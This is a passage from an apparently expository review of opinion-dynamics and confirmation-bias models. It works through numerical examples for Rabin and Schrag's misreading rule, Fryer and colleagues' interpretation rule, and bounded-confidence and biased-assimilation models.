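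*The Coevolution of Social Networks and Cognitive Dissonance* (Whitaker, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) includes all three of Matz and Wood's remedies. People in the model tolerate small differences. Mild dissonance makes them adopt a contact's view, moderate dissonance makes them try to persuade a contact, and strong dissonance makes them replace their most disagreeable contact with a random stranger. Whitaker and colleagues support this order of remedies with research on how people react to hypocrisy in members of their own group. Matz and Wood's experiments can't support it, since the students in them didn't choose their remedies. In simulations, each remedy greatly reduced dissonance, but the effects on the population varied widely.

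In contrast to Gargiulo and Huet's result, *Dissonance minimization and conversation in social networks* finds that a population can fail to reach consensus when people change their contacts to minimize dissonance. To predict whether a society will split, we therefore need to know who people connect with after leaving others, and whether any of these new contacts still disagree with them.

### Moving away from people one dislikes

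In some models, people change their opinions to disagree more with those they dislike. This follows from balance theory, in which agreeing with someone you dislike is inconsistent. It differs from backfire, in which people move away from the position that evidence supports.

The social cost function can represent this repulsion with a negative weight. Suppose α is 2, and someone at 60 gives a weight of 1.2 to their own opinion and −0.2 to the opinion of a person they dislike, who is at 40. The opinion that minimizes the cost function is 1.2 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 64, so the person moves 4 points further away. If the dislike is mutual, the two keep moving apart until they reach the ends of the scale.

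Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, looked for repulsion in two experiments at the University of Groningen. In the first, 89 students gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion, rated how much they liked that person, and answered again. On average, their opinions moved towards the other person's, and the shift was larger when the two started further apart. The fitted curve gives a shift of about 2 points for an initial distance of 20, 10 points for 50 and 17 points for 80.

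In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to create dislike before some students saw their partner's opinion. Students played a game in which they could cooperate with their partner or exploit them, and chose either a friendly or an unfriendly message. Learning that a partner had exploited them lowered a student's liking by about 18 points out of 100, and an unfriendly message lowered it by another 12. Together, these lowered the typical rating from 69 to below 40.

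The dislike procedure had little effect on the direction of opinion change. After first seeing their partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7% of cases in the group with the procedure and 7.4% in the other group. Even students who disliked a partner with a very different opinion moved towards that partner on average. At an opinion distance of 50, students moved about 2 points less towards a partner they liked 30 points less.

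Even the few moves away may not be repulsion. They happened mostly when the two opinions were already close, whereas theories of repulsion predict them at large distances. If two people give the same answer, any random change in one person's second answer increases the distance between them. Careless answering may also exaggerate the attraction at large distances, because someone near the end of the scale has more room to move towards the middle than away from it. To measure both effects, researchers would need a group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion.

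Takács and colleagues interpret the steady increase with distance as support for averaging, which conflicts with Mei and colleagues' result. But the median rule can produce the same graph. Under this rule, someone who hears only one other opinion will ignore it if they give it less than half their weight, and adopt it completely if they give it more. If a third of people adopt the other opinion and the rest ignore it, the average shift is a third of the distance, just as if everyone had moved a third of the way. In the second experiment, students didn't move at all in 58% of cases, which averaging doesn't predict if everyone gives the other person some weight. Some of them may have wanted to move a little but preferred round numbers. It would help to know whether the students who did move went all the way or stopped partway.

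The students were anonymous, interacted briefly through computers and had no rival groups to identify with. An unfriendly message from a stranger is much milder than years of political hostility, so the experiments don't rule out repulsion between committed opponents. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, came closer to that setting by recruiting people on Facebook and showing them arguments from different ideological positions. Participants again moved mostly towards the opinions they saw, though less when the source seemed ideologically distant. The study found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when the disagreement was very large.

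Even rare repulsion could matter if people met their strongest opponents often. In simulations of 50 people by Keijzer and colleagues, strong and easily triggered repulsion drove the population to opposite extremes when people could hear from nearly everyone. Filter bubbles, which show people only opinions close to their own, limited this polarization. When the researchers instead used the responses they had measured on Facebook, exposing people to a wider range of opinions reduced polarization.

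## How is confirmation bias built into Bayesian updating?

When Ruth and Sam read the same study about a food additive, Bayes' rule moved them in the same direction. To model confirmation bias, economists often keep Bayes' rule but change its inputs. In the best-known model, people sometimes mistake evidence against their view for evidence in its favour, then update correctly on what they think they saw. This makes them too confident on average. If they make these mistakes often enough, even unlimited evidence can leave them certain of something false. One experiment estimated how often people make such mistakes, and at that rate they could stay wrong permanently only if the evidence were fairly weak.

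### Misreading contrary evidence

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe a teacher who wants to know which of two pupils, Marta or Bart, is smarter. The teacher starts with no opinion and receives a series of signals, such as answers in class. Each signal points to the smarter pupil with probability θ > ½, and otherwise to the other pupil.

While the teacher has no favourite, they read every signal correctly. Once they favour one pupil, they still read signals that support that pupil correctly. But with probability q they misread a signal that supports the other pupil, and think it supports their favourite. The teacher then applies Bayes' rule, unaware of having made any mistakes:

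odds on Marta = [θ ÷ (1 − θ)]^(perceived signals for Marta − perceived signals for Bart)

If θ is 0.75, each signal the teacher perceives for Marta triples the odds on her, and each one for Bart divides them by 3. The teacher is an ordinary Bayesian when q is 0, but when q is 1 the first signal permanently determines which of the two the teacher favors.

### Overconfident believers and underconfident converts

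To see how wrong the teacher is, we can imagine an observer who knows q and which signals the teacher perceived. The observer can work out the warranted odds, meaning the odds that this information justifies.

Suppose θ is 0.75, q is 0.5 and the teacher already favours Marta. If Marta is smarter, the teacher perceives the next signal as supporting her with probability 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. If Bart is smarter, the probability is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The correct likelihood ratio is 0.875 ÷ 0.625 = 1.4, but the teacher treats it as 3. When the teacher perceives a signal as supporting Bart, the ratio of 3 in his favour is correct, because the teacher never misreads a signal that supports Marta.

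The order of the signals now matters. Here are two teachers who have each perceived three signals for Marta (M) and two for Bart (B):

| Order perceived | Teacher's odds on Marta | Warranted odds on Marta |
|---|---|---|
| M M M B B | 3 to 1 | 3 × 1.4 × 1.4 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 = 0.65 to 1 |
| B B M M M | 3 to 1 | 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 1.4 = 6.4 to 1 |

The first teacher has favoured Marta all along and may have misread some evidence for Bart. The second teacher favoured Bart until recently and may have misread evidence for Marta during that time. The second teacher's new belief in Marta is weaker than it should be.

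Overconfidence is more common than underconfidence, because someone who favours Marta now has probably favoured her most of the time. If the observer knows only the tally of three to two and weights the ten possible orders by their probability, the warranted odds are about 1.5 to 1. Rabin and Schrag prove that when all signals are equally strong and the teacher has perceived more than one, the teacher is always more confident than the tally warrants.

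If the bias is severe, the teacher may favour the less likely of the two. In Rabin and Schrag's example, θ is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the teacher has perceived four signals for Marta and three for Bart. The teacher's odds on Marta are 3 to 1, but the warranted odds are 0.63 to 1. If the tally is five to two instead, the teacher's odds rise to 27 to 1, while the warranted odds fall slightly to 0.62 to 1. A teacher with the more lopsided tally is more likely to have favoured Marta from the start, in which case most of the signals for her carry almost no information.

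Such cases are rare, because a teacher who misreads 95% of contrary signals seldom perceives a mixed set. After seven signals, the chance that this teacher holds a belief that is probably wrong is just over half a percent. The chance can be much higher when the evidence is weaker and the bias milder. With θ at 0.6 and q at 0.5, it is about 27% after 50 signals. Even so, an observer who knows which pupil the teacher favours, but not how strongly, should agree with the teacher.

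### Can a false belief last forever?

Rabin and Schrag show that a biased person who keeps receiving independent signals of this kind may never become almost certain of the truth, although an ordinary Bayesian eventually will.

Suppose Marta is smarter but the teacher favours Bart. Let the lead be the number of signals perceived for Bart minus the number perceived for Marta. The next signal raises the lead by 1 with probability

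u = (1 − θ) + qθ

and otherwise lowers it by 1. The first term covers signals that really do point to Bart, and the second covers misread signals. Mathematicians call this kind of process a random walk. If u is ½ or less, the lead is certain to return to zero at some point, and the teacher gets another chance to learn the truth. If u is more than ½, the lead tends to grow and may never return. Rearranging u > ½ gives

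q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

With θ at 0.75, the threshold is one third. We can find the probability of permanent error when q is 0.5 in four steps.

1. Let r be the chance that a lead of 1 ever returns to 0. The lead either falls at once, with probability 1 − u, or rises to 2 and then has to fall by one twice. So r = (1 − u) + u × r². The solutions are 1 and (1 − u) ÷ u, and the second applies when u is more than ½.
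2. While the teacher favours Bart, u is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, so r is 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6. The teacher has a 40% chance of never dropping the false belief.
3. While the teacher favours Marta, the lead for Marta grows with probability 0.875, so the chance of losing a lead of 1 is 0.125 ÷ 0.875 = 1/7.
4. Let W be the chance that a teacher with no opinion ends up permanently wrong. The first signal misleads with probability ¼. The teacher then either stays wrong or returns to having no opinion. If the first signal is correct, the teacher returns to having no opinion with probability 1/7. Therefore

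W = ¼ × (0.4 + 0.6 × W) + ¾ × (1/7) × W

The solution is W = 7/52, or about 13%. The other 87% of the time, the teacher becomes certain of the truth. With the same q, the chance of permanent error is about 34% if θ is 0.6 and 2% if θ is 0.9, so good evidence protects people better than a large amount of poor evidence.

A wrong first impression makes a person more likely to become certain of a false hypothesis. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, where θ is 0.551 and q is one third, a person who starts out 60% confident in the false hypothesis has nearly an 80% chance of becoming certain of it.

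More research can therefore do harm. Suppose a client can keep money safe or let an adviser put all of it into one of two investments. The right one returns 1.10 for every 1 invested, and the wrong one returns nothing. With θ at 0.75 and q at 0.5, an adviser who studies the question long enough becomes certain and is right 87% of the time. Following the advice returns about 0.95 on average for every 1 invested, so the client would do better to keep the money safe. Rabin and Schrag also suggest that it can be wiser to count how many people hold a view than to add up how sure they are. Nobody misreads a first signal, so a thousand people who each report one signal pass on all the information, while one person who reads a thousand may pass on very little.

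*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) extends the rule to any number of hypotheses and proves that a person who misreads any signal, however rarely, can be exploited by someone else.

### Which assumptions matter?

Rabin and Schrag call several of their assumptions unrealistic, including that q is the same for someone who slightly favours a hypothesis and someone who is nearly certain of it. They expect q to increase with conviction, but suspect that this wouldn't change their main results. The random walk supports this suspicion for permanent error. Even if people who are almost undecided read everything correctly, chance alone will sometimes produce a large lead for the false hypothesis, and the false belief can then last forever if q stays above the threshold at large leads.

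Rabin and Schrag also assume that people mistake contrary evidence for support, when people might instead overlook it. They expect an overlooking rule to give the same kind of results. It does, but only if the bias is stronger. If the teacher overlooks contrary signals with probability q, a false lead grows with probability 1 − θ and shrinks with probability (1 − q) × θ. The lead is more likely to grow than shrink only if q is more than 2 − 1/θ, which is twice the earlier threshold. With θ at 0.75, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds, so a q of 0.5 no longer causes permanent error.

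A third assumption is that people never reinterpret old evidence. The economist Roger Lagunoff suggested to Rabin and Schrag that someone who changes their mind may decide that the earlier evidence supported their new view all along. If people who changed their minds reinterpreted all their evidence this way, they would no longer be underconfident.

### Remembering the interpretation instead of the evidence

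Rabin and Schrag's equations don't explain why anyone would misread a signal, but their paper discusses one way it might happen. A teacher marks an unclear exam answer partly according to what they already think of the pupil. This can be reasonable, but if the teacher later treats the mark as new evidence of the pupil's ability, they count their original opinion twice.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models confirmation bias as an update rule. A fraction π of signals are unclear, and the rest either clearly support or clearly oppose a claim. A clear signal is correct with probability p. Unclear signals are equally common whether or not the claim is true, so a person with a perfect memory would ignore them when judging the claim. People in the model instead interpret an unclear signal as supporting whichever side they currently think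 more likely. They remember only the interpretation, and update on it as if the signal had been clear.

In an example by Fryer and colleagues, p is two thirds, so a signal doubles or halves the odds, and half of all signals are unclear. We can call the two people in it Iris, who starts at 75%, and Hugo, who starts at 25%. They see the same ten signals:

| Signal | Iris remembers | Iris's belief | Hugo remembers | Hugo's belief |
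|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 75% | | 25% |
| For | For | 86% | For | 40% |
| Unclear | For | 92% | Against | 25% |
| Unclear | For | 96% | Against | 14% |
| Against | Against | 92% | Against | 8% |
| For | For | 96% | For | 14% |
| Unclear | For | 98% | Against | 8% |
| For | For | 99% | For | 14% |
| Unclear | For | 99.5% | Against | 8% |
| Unclear | For | 99.7% | Against | 4% |
| Against | Against | 99.5% | Against | 2% |

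Three of the clear signals support the claim and two oppose it. If Iris and Hugo had ignored the unclear signals, they would have finished at 86% and 40%, both slightly more convinced of the claim than when they started. Instead, their beliefs diverge, although they agree about every clear signal.

Lasting error is possible if π is more than 1 − 1/(2p). This is Rabin and Schrag's threshold with π in place of q, because an unclear signal counted for the wrong side has the same effect as a misread one. Here half the signals are unclear, which is above the threshold of 25%. If the claim is true, the random walk gives Hugo a 78% chance of becoming permanently certain that it is false, and Iris a 2% chance. They see the same signals, so Iris can end up wrong only if Hugo does too, and they therefore become certain of opposite things about 76% of the time.

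Fryer and colleagues also ask when it makes sense to handle evidence like this. They imagine a parent who must repeatedly decide whether to intervene in a child's life, even when the situation is unclear, and who learns only years later whether each decision was right. The parent remembers how often they intervened but forgets which cases were doubtful. Choosing the likelier interpretation of each unclear case gives the best chance of acting correctly now, but it distorts what the parent learns. Fryer and colleagues prove that this rule is close to optimal for people who care mainly about the near future, or who are already almost certain and so expect to learn little. Patient people do better to interpret unclear cases by tossing a coin for a long time, which keeps their memories balanced, and only then follow their beliefs.

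These results depend on memory being limited. A parent who could remember that a case had been unclear would act just as well at the time and lose nothing later. The rule is therefore most plausible for small, frequent judgments, and less plausible for a few important pieces of evidence that people remember in detail.

In a second version of the model, evidence can take a range of values, such as an estimate of how much a policy will cost. People pull each new estimate towards their current belief, then average the result with that belief. If a person is as unsure of their starting belief as they are of each estimate, the starting belief keeps half its weight however many estimates they see. Suppose the true cost is 20. On average, someone who starts at 80 settles at about 50, and someone who starts at 40 settles at about 30. This version explains why people might never agree, but it can't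 produce divergence, because the gap between these two people only ever shrinks.

### When people misread each other

Other people's opinions can also serve as signals. *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias* (Nishi and Masuda, 2013) applies Rabin and Schrag's rule to a population that gets no outside information. At each step, one randomly chosen person listens to another, who states opinion A or B. A speaker who is certain of A states A with probability θ. If the statement conflicts with the listener's own view, the listener misreads it with probability q. The listener then applies Bayes' rule.

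Nishi and Masuda simulated 100 people who all started undecided, with θ at 0.99. Without bias, everyone agreed in all 1,000 simulations, on A in about half of them and on B in the rest. They also became almost certain, though there was no evidence for either opinion, because they treated every statement as fresh evidence when it only reflected what the speaker had heard from others.

With only two people, confirmation bias can cause lasting disagreement when q is more than 1 − 1/(2θ), the same threshold as before. Someone who keeps listening to a committed opponent is like the teacher who favours the wrong pupil, because most of the signals contradict their belief and they can keep it only by misreading them.

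In a large population, a much weaker bias is enough, because people also hear from those who agree with them. Suppose statements are almost perfectly reliable and a share x of the population firmly holds the minority view. A member of the minority perceives support for that view with probability x + q × (1 − x). The view can last if this is more than ½, which requires

x > (½ − q) ÷ (1 − q)

If q is 0.2, the minority must be at least 37.5% of the population. If q is 0.4, about 17% is enough. This rough calculation helps explain Nishi and Masuda's simulations, in which a weak bias allowed only nearly even splits to last, while a stronger one let smaller minorities survive too. When one person started out opposed to everyone else, lasting disagreement was very unlikely unless q was more than about 0.5. When the population started in two equal camps, the bias needed for lasting disagreement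 fell quickly as the population grew. With q close to 1, the final splits became more even again because each person kept whichever opinion they happened to hear first.

### Later rules

Liu (2024), in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, objects that people in experiments usually update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. A person who misreads a signal in Rabin and Schrag's model moves in the wrong direction. Liu proposes a rule that keeps the evidence intact and adds a bias:

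new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × bias

The bias favours possibilities that the person already thinks likely and those the person wants to be true. Liu derives the rule from three axioms, basic conditions that a person's beliefs must satisfy.

The rule does not specify the exact size of the bias, so suppose, for illustration, that it is the old odds raised to the power 0.2. Ruth, who thinks there is a 20% chance that the additive is harmful, has old odds of 0.25 and a bias of 0.76. The study with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her probability to 36%, instead of the 43% that Bayes' rule gives. Sam goes from 80% to 94% instead of 92%. If a weaker study has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, Ruth drops to 19% while Sam rises to 86%. Under this rule, strong evidence moves both people in the direction it supports, but weak evidence can move them in opposite directions. Oddly, in this example,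 even a study with a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way, would make both of them more certain of their existing views.

*Inertial Updating* (2023) describes a rule in which people give extra weight to any possibility they consider more than 50% likely. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and then learns that the third is innocent. Bayes' rule raises the first suspect's probability to 63%, but an extra weight of 0.2 raises it to 70%. If the detective learns instead that the first suspect is innocent, the bias disappears and the other two get the same probabilities as under Bayes' rule. In *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022), people give too little weight to observations that contradict their beliefs.

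### Experimental tests

Fryer and colleagues tested their rule online with 608 people. Participants read six summaries of research on whether human activity is raising temperatures and six on whether the death penalty deters murder. They used scales from −8 to +8 to give their opinion of each claim before and after reading, and to rate what each summary showed. Those who started one point more favourable to a claim rated the summaries about 0.05 to 0.13 points more favourable to it. This supports the first half of the rule, in which beliefs shape interpretation, but an unbiased person might also rate them this way.

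The second half, in which people treat their interpretation as new evidence, has weaker support. After reading the summaries, 55% of participants were further from the average opinion on at least one topic, but the figure for each topic alone was only 33%. Everyone read the summaries, so we don't know how many people would have moved that far just by answering the same question twice. The spread of opinions grew significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that people with more complicated background beliefs could diverge without any bias, and *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce divergence.

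One result from Fryer and colleagues fits neither their own rule nor Rabin and Schrag's. People's starting beliefs mainly affected how they rated summaries on their own side. Among those who accepted that humans are warming the climate, a belief one point stronger went with a rating 0.28 points higher for summaries that supported it, but only 0.04 points higher for summaries that opposed it. Rabin and Schrag instead assume that people read supporting evidence correctly and distort opposing evidence. Fryer and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to establish this pattern.

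The results of an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues more closely match the idea of storing interpretations. Almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with treating unclear advice as good when it came from the adviser they preferred.

Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2017), in *Signal perception and belief updating*, estimated q itself. They showed 157 students in Rotterdam the results of spinning a wheel that was part yellow and part brown, in unknown proportions. The students chose between bets before the first spin and after the third, sixth and ninth. From these choices, Aydogan and colleagues calculated how many spins of each colour the students seemed to have taken into account. On average, the students acted as if they had missed 65% of all spins and misread 17% of those that contradicted their expectations. The study inferred this misreading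 from the bets, and a student who saw every colour correctly but gave too little weight to surprises could have made similar choices.

If q is 0.17, a person can become permanently certain of something false only if θ is below about 0.60. The missed spins don't change this, because missing both colours equally often slows learning without biasing it. But the students had no reason to prefer yellow or brown, and q may be higher when people care about the answer. Gary Charness and Chetan Dave tested this in 2017 by paying some participants slightly more if one of two possibilities was true. Mapping Ignorance's *An experiment on confirmation bias* quotes their conclusion that this small difference in pay substantially changed how people updated. Liu asked people neutral and political questions and found biases towards what they already thought likely and towards what they wanted to be true,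 though individuals varied a lot. The bias towards what they wanted to be true was stronger in later rounds, when people also answered faster.

Even a q of 0.17 could keep a large population divided. By the rough calculation for Nishi and Masuda's model, a minority of about 40% would be large enough to persist indefinitely.

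## How is confirmation bias built into models of groups?

Rabin and Schrag's teacher learns alone from a series of signals, but in most models of groups, people learn from each other's opinions. Modellers call several quite different update rules "confirmation bias". Some rules make people discount anyone who disagrees with them. These rules can leave a group divided, but nobody becomes more extreme than the group's most extreme member was at the start. Another rule makes people discount the part they disagree with in what they hear, from friends and opponents alike, and it can drive moderate people to opposite extremes.

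An example conversation shows how the models differ. Vera's confidence that a congestion charge would help her city is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. She talks to Karl, whose confidence is 0.2, and gives his opinion the same weight as her own. Under the averaging rule, her confidence falls to 0.45.

### Ignoring distant opinions

Under bounded confidence, people average only with those whose opinions lie within a set distance ε of their own. *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) credits two teams with proposing the idea independently: Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, and Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause. In Deffuant's version, two people meet at random. If their opinions are no more than ε apart, then

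xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ × [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

and the other person moves the same fraction μ of the way in return. With μ at ½ they meet in the middle, as people did in Gargiulo and Huet's simulations. In the Hegselmann–Krause version, everyone updates at once:

xᵢ(t+1) = mean of every xⱼ(t) that is within ε of xᵢ(t), with xᵢ(t) included

According to *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017), the two models differ mainly in who communicates with whom. If ε is 0.3, Vera ignores Karl in either model and stays at 0.70.

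To see how a threshold splits a group, suppose six people start evenly spread and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε at 0.24.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
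| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

C and D start close enough to influence each other, and for three rounds they keep the two sides of the group connected. In round 4, A comes within C's range and F comes within D's. C and D are now each influenced by more people on their own side, so they move apart and stop influencing each other. The two camps are then 0.37 apart, which is more than ε, so no one's opinion changes again.

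In a large population whose opinions start evenly spread, the number of camps is roughly 1 ÷ (2ε), because each camp absorbs the people within about ε on either side of it. A threshold of ε = 0.1 leaves about five camps. According to Starnini and colleagues, everyone ends up agreeing in Deffuant's version if ε is above ½.

### Discomfort with a ceiling

Modellers usually explain bounded confidence by confirmation bias, but we can also derive it from dissonance. Averaging follows from a discomfort that grows with the square of the distance between opinions. Suppose instead that the discomfort stops growing at ε:

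cost of a distance d = d² if d is at most ε, and ε² if d is larger

As before, the person adds up the costs of disagreeing with everyone, including their own current opinion. Moving slightly doesn't change the cost of disagreeing with someone more than ε away, because that cost is already at its ceiling. Only nearby people exert any pull. If we treat the set of nearby people as fixed, the total cost is lowest where

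Σ 2(z − xⱼ) = 0, summed over the nearby people

The solution z is the mean of the opinions within range, which is the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Moving to z never raises the person's total cost. If the move takes someone out of range, the cost of disagreeing with them is capped at ε². If it brings someone new into range, that cost falls below ε².

The derivation works only if people trying to reduce dissonance look close to their present opinion. Suppose Vera, at 0.7, hears five people who are all at 0.2, and ε is 0.3. If she stays where she is, her dissonance is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. Jumping to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.09, which comes from the distance to her old opinion. Someone who compared every possible opinion would jump, but someone who tried only small changes would find that none reduced the dissonance, and would stay.

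The same rule can therefore describe two people with different motives. One finds Karl's view as uncomfortable as any view can be, but moving a little closer to it doesn't reduce the discomfort. The other considers such a distant view worthless as evidence and feels no discomfort. We can't tell them apart by their opinions, but the experiment suggested earlier, which measures discomfort at many distances, could show whether discomfort stops increasing beyond some distance.

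### Discounting distant opinions gradually

Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, replace the threshold with a smooth discount:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + (1/nᵢ) × Σ (1 − |xⱼ − xᵢ|) × Iⱼᵢ × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here Iⱼᵢ is the influence of person j on person i, from 0 to 1, and nᵢ is the number of people who influence person i, including person i. The factor 1 − |xⱼ − xᵢ| represents the confirmation bias. Vera and Karl are 0.5 apart, so the bias halves his effect on her. If his influence on her is 1, she moves to 0.7 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.575.

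Under this rule, people shift most in response to opinions half the scale away. A listener at 0.1 moves by 0.08 towards someone at 0.9, the same amount as towards someone at 0.3. By contrast, the students in Takács and colleagues' first experiment shifted most in response to the most distant opinions.

The effect on a group is very different from that of a threshold. Suppose Karl updates in the same way as Vera. If the gap between them is g, each closes ½ × g × (1 − g) of it, which leaves

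g − g × (1 − g) = g²

A gap of 0.5 therefore shrinks to 0.25 and then to 0.06. A gap of 0.99 also closes, but it takes seven rounds to fall by half. Only a gap of exactly 1 lasts forever, because the discount is then complete.

Alvim and colleagues prove a similar result for whole networks. If the network is strongly connected, everyone's opinions converge, unless every person starts at exactly 0 or 1. This happens because the highest opinion can never rise, the lowest can never fall, and some influence always passes between them. Lasting disagreement has to come from something else, such as a group with no links to the rest, or people who influence others more than others influence them. In one simulation, two media outlets held opinions at opposite ends of the scale and were not influenced by anyone. The outlets never agreed, but everyone else in a population of 1,000 ended up at 0.5, halfway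 between them.

Disagreement can also look worse before it disappears. Alvim and colleagues use a measure of polarization from the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, which divides the scale into five bands:

polarization = 1,000 × Σ πᵢ^2.6 × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here πᵢ is the share of people in band i, yᵢ is the band's midpoint, and the sum covers every pair of bands in both orders. The large exponent makes the measure sensitive to big, uniform camps. A population spread evenly over the five bands scores about 24. If it gathers into two equal camps at 0.3 and 0.7, the score rises to about 66, even though the average squared distance between people halves. In the simulations, the score rose this way when two groups had only weak links to each other, because each group reached internal agreement before the two slowly converged.

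### Revising a whole probability distribution

A single number can't distinguish a person who is sure of a middling answer from one who has no idea. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, therefore represent an opinion as a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The person first averages their own probability pₖ for answer k with the other person's probability qₖ, giving their own opinion a weight of w. They then pull the result back towards what they already thought:

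new pₖ = √( pₖ × [w × pₖ + (1 − w) × qₖ] ) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all answers)

A person who considers an answer impossible continues to do so, whatever anyone else says. People also don't change their opinion if the other person's opinion is identical to theirs or doesn't overlap with it at all.

Vera gives a probability of 0.7 to "the charge would help" and 0.3 to "it wouldn't", the only two answers. Karl gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If w is ½, the averages are 0.45 and 0.55. Multiplying each average by Vera's old probability for that answer and taking the square root gives 0.56 and 0.41. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.58 and 0.42.

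The rule behaves less like averaging when the opinions are further apart. In one of Allahverdyan and Galstyan's examples, the listener gives three possible answers probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and the speaker gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. If the speaker keeps repeating this opinion, the listener's probability for the third answer rises from 1% to 9%, 25%, 42% and then 57%. The third statement raises it most, whereas under averaging the first would. The listener eventually converges on the speaker's opinion, so this form of confirmation bias only delays persuasion.

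The rule also predicts that opinion change first grows with distance and then shrinks. Allahverdyan and Galstyan cite several older persuasion experiments that found this pattern, but Takács and colleagues' experiment did not find it.

If the speaker is confident and the two opinions are moderately far apart, the listener can end up with two peaks of probability, one near their own earlier opinion and one near the speaker's. Allahverdyan and Galstyan call this cognitive dissonance, but it needn't involve any inconsistency. For example, a forecaster can consistently hold a two-peaked opinion by expecting either a direct hit from a storm or clear skies.

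To represent backfire, Allahverdyan and Galstyan let w exceed 1, which gives the speaker's opinion a negative weight. With w at 1.2, Karl's remark moves Vera from 0.70 to 0.75. This describes backfire but doesn't explain it, because the modeller has to decide beforehand which speakers get a negative weight. They also apply their rule to only two or three people at a time and leave larger groups to future work.

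### Discounting what people say

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, treat every opinion as a mixture. Karl's 0.2 counts as 0.2 of support for the charge and 0.8 of support for the other side. Vera weights each part by how much she already agrees with it, raised to a power b:

new x = [w × x + xᵇ × s] ÷ [w + xᵇ × s + (1 − x)ᵇ × (d − s)]

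Here w is the weight of her own opinion, s is the weighted sum of the opinions she hears, and d is the total weight of the people she hears them from. With Karl alone, w and d are 1 and s is 0.2. If b is 0, the powers equal 1 and the rule reduces to averaging. If b is 1, she counts Karl's support for the charge as 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and his opposition as 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so her new opinion is

(0.7 + 0.14) ÷ (1 + 0.14 + 0.24) = 0.61

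If b is 2, the result is 0.68.

The rules differ more if Vera listens to a neutral source at 0.5. The last column of the table shows another test, in which an undecided person hears from someone at 0 and then from someone at 1.

| Rule | Vera (0.7) hears 0.2 | Vera (0.7) hears 0.5 | Undecided person hears 0, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Bounded confidence (ε = 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
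| Alvim and colleagues | 0.575 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Allahverdyan and Galstyan (w = ½) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Dandekar and colleagues, b = 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Dandekar and colleagues, b = 2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

When b is 2, the neutral source makes Vera more convinced. Its support for the charge counts for 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245 with her, and its opposition for only 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045. Dandekar and colleagues designed their rule to reproduce this kind of response, which Lord and colleagues had reported in people who read mixed evidence about the death penalty.

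The last column shows that rules with the same label can produce opposite effects. A result above 0.5 means the latest opinion counted for more, and a result below 0.5 means the earliest did. Psychologists often cite the lasting effect of early information as a sign of confirmation bias, and Rabin and Schrag's model produces it. Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule gives the opposite result. They report that in experiments the latest information usually has more effect if researchers measure opinions straight away, and the earliest has more effect after a delay. Their model has no long-term memory, so it can't explain this change.

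The value b = 1 is special. If we divide the formula for x by the matching formula for 1 − x, we get

new odds = old odds × (w + s) ÷ (w + d − s)

Hearing Karl multiplies the odds of anyone who gives him this much weight by 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or two thirds, whatever they thought before. This is Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio, which is 1 for a neutral source. So if x is a probability, a person with b at 1 may not be biased. That person seems biased only compared with someone who averages, and who would become less sure of a well-supported belief after hearing from somebody with no opinion.

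When b is above 1, people treat the same source differently depending on what they already think. If a source keeps repeating the same opinion s, there is a tipping point, and people above it move to 1 while people below it move to 0. With d at 1, the odds at the tipping point are

[s ÷ (1 − s)]^(1 ÷ (1 − b))

If b is 2, the tipping point is 1 − s, which for Karl is 0.8. Vera is below it, so hearing Karl often enough would bring her down to 0. Someone at 0.9 would move up to 0.91 after one conversation and eventually to 1. The rule therefore produces backfire, but only in people who already hold a strong opinion.

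If b is below 1, the same formula gives the point where everyone settles, whatever they thought at first. When b is ½, people who hear only Karl end up at about 0.06, which is more extreme than Karl.

### Why mixing with similar people isn't enough

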